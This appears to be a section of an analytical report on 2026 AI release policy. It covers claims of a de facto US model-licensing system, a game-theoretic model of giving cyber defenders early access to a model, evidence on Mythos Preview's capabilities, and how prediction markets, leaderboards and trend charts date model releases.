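The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. It complained that nobody knew the requirements, including the administration, which seemed not to know what standards would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the restrictions on GPT-5.6 that the government was applying a policy to the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

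The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the fullest version of the argument. The think tank, a frequent opponent of the administration, reasons that the export controls worked as a threat, because OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its newest product overnight and so had good reason to agree when officials asked it for a "voluntary" limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which implies the company had been waiting for permission. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but refused to publish it. The think tank worries that a president could use a secret process to favour companies he liked, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model.

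The administration denies having such a system. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied in a post that it was overseeing AI models. Officials defended the controls on Anthropic as an ordinary use of existing powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

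Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department's powers extended that far. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated a model itself, separate from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill that would let it control remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

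Just Security, a legal journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order, because it had not invoked any statute that allowed one. Courts would quickly block an attempt to enforce such a system without a plausible legal basis. Companies have less protection against pressure than against formal licensing. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic after 18 days, which is very little time for a court case, so a company could lose weeks of sales even if it eventually won.

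The critics were almost literally right about Anthropic. The Commerce letter required a licence only for foreign nationals, but its practical effect was a ban on everyone. OpenAI's case is less certain because the company held its preview in response to a request and has not said what would have happened if it had refused. The system would look voluntary if a developer declined to take part, released a model as capable as Mythos and suffered no penalty. Publishing the framework would also help clarify the matter, since companies could then see what tests their models had to pass and how long officials had to respond.

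### A game between a laboratory, defenders and attackers

The order and Project Glasswing are both based on the assumption that defenders benefit from getting a model before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond to it.

The laboratory moves first by choosing how many weeks to give a new AI model to the defender alone. It can also release the model to both sides immediately, or withhold it from both for the whole game. The defender and attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, a player may attempt one step on one flaw.

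The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. Shipping the patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new software to see what changed. Shipping always works, but each of the other steps has a fixed chance of success per attempt, and a better AI model raises those chances.

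| Step | Chance of success per week, Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (both sides) | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 25% chance of success takes four weeks on average. Adding up the average times for each step shows why a head start matters:

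attacker with Mythos = 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

defender with Mythos = 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

The final term, 1, is the week needed to ship the patch. The same calculation with Opus 4.6 gives 11.7 weeks for the attacker and 13.2 for the defender. If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0.

| Policy | Attacker ready to attack | Defender ships patch | First on average |
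|---|---|---|---|
| Release to both | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Withhold from both | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Head start for the defender | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

These averages are for a single flaw and assume the head start lasts long enough. Landolt and colleagues solved the full game by working backwards from the final week. They measured the defender's welfare as a negative number that includes the damage from attacks and the costs of using AI. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.

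When the attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, and attacks became more frequent. When only the defender had Mythos and the attacker stayed at Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare was −9.47, or 28% less damage than when both had Mythos. Attack frequency was also about a quarter lower, at 0.26 instead of 0.34.

The laboratory's best plan also depends on what waiting costs it:

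laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of a week's delay × weeks of delay)

With two flaws and a loss to the laboratory of 0.05 units for each week of delay, the best head start was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it raised welfare by 3.48 units and cut attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The laboratory lost 1.2 units over the 24 weeks, leaving a net gain of about 2.3 units.

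### How far to trust the result

The delay cost is the least certain number in the model. Landolt and colleagues could not estimate it from public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one that made the decision interesting. If the delay cost were more than 0.145 units a week (3.48 ÷ 24), about three times their figure, a 24-week head start would be worse for the laboratory than immediate release, though a shorter one might still be worthwhile. Nobody has put a dollar value on the damage unit, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's delay cost was above that threshold.

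The recommended length also changes a lot with the number of flaws. With one flaw, the median best head start for the move to Mythos was 12 weeks, and 80% of the simulated cases fell between 9 and 15 weeks (63 to 105 days). That range happens to include Anthropic's actual head start of 63 or 85 days. With two flaws, the median doubled to 24 weeks. The game becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, and real companies have hundreds.

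In April, for example, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, according to ProPublica reporting carried by Techdirt. A manager told colleagues that the model was finding bugs faster than they could patch them, and engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. The defender in the game attempts one step a week, so it would need about 31 years to patch, test and ship fixes for those 231 bugs. Microsoft can work on many at once. But a company's capacity to make repairs limits how much a head start helps, and the game is of little use for estimating that capacity when a model finds hundreds of flaws in a month.

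The nine weeks assumed for installing patches may be too short. Landolt and colleagues took a survey's average repair time of 63 days and used it as the time until every user has the patch. If users install a patch at a steady rate, the last user takes twice as long as the average, so it would take 18 weeks for every user to have the patch. More systems would then remain exposed under every release policy.

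The probabilities come from another AI model, GPT-5.1. It played five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimated each chance of success from benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates according to how much the five disagreed, a head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases for every new model they studied. The result therefore holds despite small disagreements between the simulated experts, but it could still be wrong if they all made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely because one model played all five roles.

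Some assumptions make defenders look stronger than they are, such as that the defender always knows how far the attacker has got, which no real company does. Others exaggerate the harm, since the attacker cares only about damage and ignores its own costs. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither kind of assumption changes the ranking of the policies, because the benefit comes from having the better model. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to trust the exact numbers.

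The game has only one laboratory, so attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of attacking a web browser's software. OpenAI's safeguards limited what attackers could do with it, but a 24-week head start from Anthropic alone would probably have lost much of its value after 13 weeks.

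There is also only one defender, who always gets early access. This leaves out the main point of OpenAI's objection. A hospital or small software company outside the programme gets no head start and benefits only if it uses products that members have repaired. Excluding most defenders may still be sensible if the members maintain widely used software, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's wider release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. The case for exclusion is much weaker for software that organisations write for themselves.

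The game also omits safeguards, which were central to Anthropic's approach. In the game, public release gives the attacker the full model. With Fable 5, Anthropic gave the public most of the model's abilities but tried to keep its hacking ability from everyone outside the trusted group. If the classifiers work, Anthropic can preserve the defenders' lead without delaying the rest of the product, which greatly reduces the drawback of a long head start. If attackers find a general way around them, the lead disappears at once. The game therefore supports giving defenders early access, but it cannot show whether Anthropic should have released Fable 5 before or after 9 June.

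### Judging Mythos without access to it

Whether Mythos Preview needed to be restricted depended on how capable it was, which most people could not test. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic claimed great power for a model outsiders could not evaluate. After months of argument, some people were still unsure. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" after critics called his video about the model alarmist.

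A few outsiders did have access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a "step up" over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that require many steps. Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, because it had tested the model on vulnerable networks.

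On 11 June, 65 days after the announcement, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence. It distinguished discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Much of the debate had mixed up these two skills.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

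Many people had nevertheless concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found two causes. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members received a much stronger version in April. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. Newer and harder tests revealed the difference. The restricted release made Mythos Preview look weaker than it was, because readers could not try the April version themselves.

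For discovery, the evidence was weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This coincided with Glasswing, but so did a surge in spending, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use. The number found depends on both:

vulnerabilities found = money spent searching × vulnerabilities found per dollar

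A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many as before. If companies also spent 3.6 times as much on the search, the whole increase could have happened without any improvement in AI, and crediting all of it to Mythos would overrate the model. Mozilla's tenfold increase could also reflect more searching, unless Mozilla searched equally hard with both models.

Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported mixed results. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find, and the result is weaker evidence of how the model performs on less carefully checked software.

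Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Its clearest practical benefits for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which both save time for the people who check each report.

Outsiders could judge one of Anthropic's two main claims fairly well within about two months because the AI Security Institute, benchmark makers and some Glasswing members had used the model and published results. General access to Fable 5 added little, since its classifiers blocked the tasks in dispute. To settle the question of discovery, someone with access to Mythos would need to give it and an older model the same unexamined software and the same budget, then count the real flaws each found.

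## How prediction markets, rankings and trend charts date a model

Many people follow AI through prediction markets, rankings and trend charts, all of which need a date for each model. For GPT-5.6, that date could be 26 June 2026, when OpenAI announced it, or 9 July, when it became generally available. The choice can change which company appears to lead and how fast AI appears to improve.

### The GPT-5.6 contracts

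Polymarket is a website where people bet on future events with cryptocurrency. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 74 cents implies a chance of about 74%. Afterwards, anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a deposit. If others dispute it, the decision can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters should follow the market's resolution criteria, the written rules traders saw when they bet.

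Polymarket Explorer's *When will GPT-5.6 be released?* reproduces the detailed rules for the contracts on the model's exact release date. The rules cover the following cases.

| What happens | Does it count as a release? |
|---|---|
| Anyone can use the model | Yes |
| OpenAI opens a beta test to everyone | Yes |
| OpenAI opens a waitlist and admits people on a rolling basis | Yes |
| OpenAI gives access only to a closed group | No |
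| The model's name appears on OpenAI's website by mistake | No |
| OpenAI skips a number and releases GPT-5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 instead | No |

Official information from OpenAI is the main evidence, with credible news reports as a check.

This standard is looser than general availability because an open waitlist is enough. DALL-E 2 would have counted as released when OpenAI began admitting people from its waitlist in May 2022, 133 days before general availability.

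GPT-5.6 had no such waitlist. Its limited preview (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*) was private access under the rules, so only the public release (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*) counted.

Traders had expected GPT-5.6 sooner. The June contract stood at 74 cents on 30 April, according to *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026), a page on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket. Later prices come from Orrery and from Polymarket's *GPT-5.6 released on...?*

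| Date of price | Contract | Price of "Yes" | Amount traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Released by 30 June | 74¢ | $685 in a day |
| About 1 May | Released by 30 June | 68¢ | $660 in a day |
| About 18 May | Released by 30 June | 92¢ | $224 |
| 23 June | Released by 10 July | 47¢ | $2,300 in a day |
| 23 June | Released on 26 June | 8¢ | $309 in total |
| 23 June | Released on 9 July | 21¢ | $185 in total |
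| 1 July | Released on 9 July | 13¢ | Not given |

Under the rules, the preview on 26 June did not qualify the June contract for a "Yes" payout, so anyone who had paid 92 cents in May lost the full amount. Later trading is consistent with a "No" settlement. Orrery's *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 9, 2026?* (2026) still showed a live price on 1 July, and *Will GPT-5.6 be released on July 17, 2026?* did around 5 July, although only one date in that set could pay out.

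Traders had become less confident before the preview. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 10, 2026?* (2026) shows a price of 47 cents on 23 June for a release by 10 July. The contract for 30 June should have been worth no more than that, because any release by 30 June would also meet the later deadline. Eleven days earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, which may have made traders expect trouble for OpenAI too.

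The May price predicted availability poorly but reflected OpenAI's intentions well, since the company had planned an open launch on 26 June. The Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and the result, shows how much the wording matters. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

score for "announced by 30 June" = (0.92 − 1)² ≈ 0.01

score for "available by 30 June" = (0.92 − 0)² ≈ 0.85

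The model was finished and a few companies were using it, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take the June contract's failure as a sign of slow technical progress.

### Thin trading

These prices were based on very little trading. The exact-date contracts that Polymarket Explorer listed in May had attracted 57 traders and about $3,000. When the June contract rose 14 cents in a day at the end of April, traders had exchanged only $685, and Orrery warned around 1 May that small orders could move the price. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 5, 2026?* shows the most extreme case, a price of 52 cents after $5 of trading in a day. Buyers' and sellers' best offers were 41 cents apart, so the price gave almost no information about whether the model would be released by that date.

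The exact-date prices were also inconsistent with each other. On 23 June the prices for the dates up to 15 July added up to about 239 cents, although at most one of those dates could win. Someone who could have sold one share of each date at those prices would have collected $2.39 and owed at most $1. That nobody had taken this easy profit suggests that few of the prices were available for real trades. Scaling them down so that they add up to 100% gives a rough correction:

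chance of release on 9 July = 21 ÷ 239 ≈ 9%

Even this is probably too high, since it assumes no chance of a release after 15 July. A price based on limited trading can still be useful, but a headline that quotes it as the market's view should also give the amount of money behind it.

### When is a platform "live"?

A much larger market had vaguer wording. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over a bet on whether Polymarket would launch its own American platform before the end of 2025. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that made it "live", and in early December the question went to a blockchain vote.

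The GPT-5.6 rules would have settled the matter easily, because a small group of testers is a closed beta. Someone who bet on the American launch had to guess both what Polymarket would do and how voters would read one word. With $59 million at stake, the losing side had good reason to argue for its reading, whereas few people would contest a market worth $3,000.

Polymarket was in an awkward position because it both hosted the bet and controlled the launch. AI companies have similar power over bets on their models. OpenAI could have changed the outcome of the June contract by adding a public waitlist to its preview, even if it had admitted almost nobody off the list that month.

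### Bets by insiders

People who know a company's plans can profit from these markets. In December 2025 a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The bets added to suspicions that some traders on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi work at technology companies. More of these companies were making sure their rules against trading stocks on confidential information also covered prediction markets.

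A well-timed bet doesn't prove that the bettor had inside knowledge. If 50 people without inside knowledge each make a bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning, about five will win, and those five will attract attention. An election case from November 2026 shows why the rest of an account's history matters. The New York Times had raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate races. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider record and found that it suggested other explanations. Checking the OpenAI bets in the same way would mean counting each account's losses and seeing whether it bet more than usual just before releases that OpenAI had not announced in advance.

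Insider betting helps forecasters by moving the price towards the truth before the company says anything, but the traders who take the other side lose money. With GPT-5.6, though, an OpenAI employee who bet on the company's own plan would have lost money when the government's request changed it. The price for 9 July was still only 13 cents eight days before the release, so there is no sign that anyone with reliable information was betting heavily on that date.

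### Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the table

Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests AI models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. On 28 October 2026, the day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, the company published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which ranked the model first in the index with 59 points. The article described Carbon as available only to selected users and "not yet publicly available".

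The headline of 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026) announced that Google had officially released Carbon and that Gemini was back at number one in the world. Only the body of the article mentioned that ordinary users couldn't try it yet and that Google had given no clear date for when they could.

| Model | Score on 28 October | Could any developer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | No |
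| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Yes |

Among models that any developer could use, Google's best trailed Anthropic's by eight points. A reader could easily have concluded instead that Google was selling the best model, one point ahead of Anthropic. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a buyer's guide, advised companies choosing a model that week to plan on Argon and treat Carbon as a later upgrade.

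Developers got Carbon on 10 November, one day after Anthropic released the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5.2, so it was never the best model available to developers. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan, however, had it from the end of October. By 18 November, Carbon also trailed GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Because the top position changed hands this quickly, the two-week preview mattered a great deal.

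Artificial Analysis can score only models it has access to, so a more advanced model may exist than the one ranked first on its index. The index leaves out models that companies keep entirely to themselves, such as the one that wrote OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts in October. Because it includes previews, the index falls somewhere between the public frontier and the internal one, depending on which companies share unreleased models with testers.

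Artificial Analysis labels such models "No publicly available API" in its charts, but the label is easy to lose when someone copies a score into a spreadsheet, and the date beside it can mislead. Its page for *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* listed the model as both "Released September 2026" and "Not publicly available". According to 凤凰网, Argon launched about two weeks before Carbon, in mid-October.

Scores from different months also may not be comparable, because the index can change. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. Four weeks later, on a new version of the index with harder and partly private tests, Argon had 50 and Astra 57. Neither change meant that the model had got better or worse. Comparing Carbon's 59 with Argon's old 53 gives a gain of six points, but the gain on the same tests was nine.

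A ranking can also include a model that the public can no longer use. On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed it first on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, with a rating of 1818. Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available during the few weeks that Fable 5 was withdrawn, was second with 1638. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 180-point lead would be expected to win about 74% of direct comparisons.

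### The dates behind trend charts

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Its data include both the release date of the version tested and the date the model was first published. For o3, these dates are 117 days apart because of the December 2024 preview. Epoch AI uses release dates when it measures how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones.

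A model with "preview" in its name can still get a score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which developers could use through the API, has one. Epoch AI tested some versions of GPT-5.5 before release but dated them to the release on 23 April 2026. Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased, has a date but no score, because a model needs enough public benchmark results to be scored. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate may understate the gap between open and closed models.

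METR plots its measure of task length, called a time horizon, against each model's release date. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the chart covers public models, and the group publishes an estimate once a model is public. METR added o3 on the day of its release and lists no entry for the December preview.

Mythos Preview doesn't fit this policy well. METR added an early version to the chart on 8 May 2026, 31 days after Anthropic announced the model, although the model never reached general availability. At that point the chart still had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which the public could use. METR explains that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that it cannot cover every model. It tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

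| Source | Date it uses | Limited previews | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's GPT-5.6 contracts | First public access, including an open waitlist | Don't count | Don't count |
| Artificial Analysis | Announcement, in Argon's case | Ranked, with a label | Absent unless the developer gives access |
| Epoch AI | Release of the version tested | Scored if enough public results exist | Listed without a score if results are lacking |
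| METR | Release | Usually absent, but Mythos Preview is included | Not published |

### Moving the date of a closed model

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. A closed model counted as clearly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of simulated reruns of the data, a threshold that allows for uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would have made the average lag six months.

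For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, 153 days earlier. By the scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

The result depends on the date of the closed model:

lag = date when an open model catches up − date of the closed model

If an open model matched Mythos Preview on 7 August, it would lag the 7 April announcement of Mythos Preview by exactly four months. Measured from 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the lag would be 63 days shorter.

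lag from the announcement of Mythos Preview = 122 days

lag from the release of Fable 5 = 122 − 63 = 59 days

The open model's developer would appear two months behind instead of four, even though neither company's technology had changed. Under the stricter test, a lag of 183 days would fall to 120.

The average for all closed models would change much less, because most have no such gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, each have the same publication and release date in Epoch AI's data. Still, 63 days is about twice the increase Epoch AI found in the average lag, from three months in its earlier estimate (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four. If several leading companies began restricting their models for two months, the choice of date would matter more than that increase.

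The release of Fable 5 is the better starting date for a company deciding whether to pay for a closed model or download an open one, because the company could use either of the models being compared. A government that wants to know how far Chinese developers are behind American ones should start from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or from the first internal use on 24 February if it trusts that date. Fable 5 was also newer than Mythos Preview, so an open model could match one without matching the other.

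### Moving a trend line

Changing the dates shifts a growth trend by the same formula that turned a lead in months into a lead in capability. If time horizons double every T days and every model reaches the public g days after its announcement, the line for announcement dates is higher than the line for availability dates by a constant factor:

trend by announcement ÷ trend by availability = 2^(g/T)

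METR's original estimate of T was about seven months. With the larger set of tasks it adopted in early 2026, growth since 2024 has been roughly tenfold a year, which gives a shorter doubling time:

T = 365 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 110 days

The table uses both values, plus a third that assumes progress has since become twice as fast. METR's chart can't show whether it has, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

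| Gap between announcement and availability | T = 213 days (seven months) | T = 110 days | T = 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6) | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 63 days (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.23 | 1.49 | 2.21 |
| 117 days (o3) | 1.46 | 2.09 | 4.37 |

With a gap of 63 days and the current doubling time of 110 days, a trend that has reached 12 hours when models are dated by announcement has reached only about 8 hours on the same day when they are dated by availability (12 ÷ 1.49). With the old doubling time of seven months, the second figure would be nearly 10 hours.

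If the gap stays the same for every model, the choice of date moves the line but doesn't change its slope, so both charts give the same doubling time. A growing gap does change the slope. Suppose models double their time horizons every 110 days by announcement date, while the gap rises from zero to 63 days over a year. The same improvement then takes 428 days to reach the public instead of 365:

doubling time by availability = 110 × (428 ÷ 365) ≈ 129 days

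A reader of the second chart would think that progress had slowed when only access had.

Mixing the two kinds of date in one chart causes larger errors, especially over short periods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later, but the public waited 124 days after the Opus 4.6 release for Fable 5. Measuring from one model's release to the next one's announcement therefore gives about twice the rate of improvement that customers saw. It also overstates the pace inside Anthropic, whose staff appear to have had Opus 4.6 for some time before 5 February.
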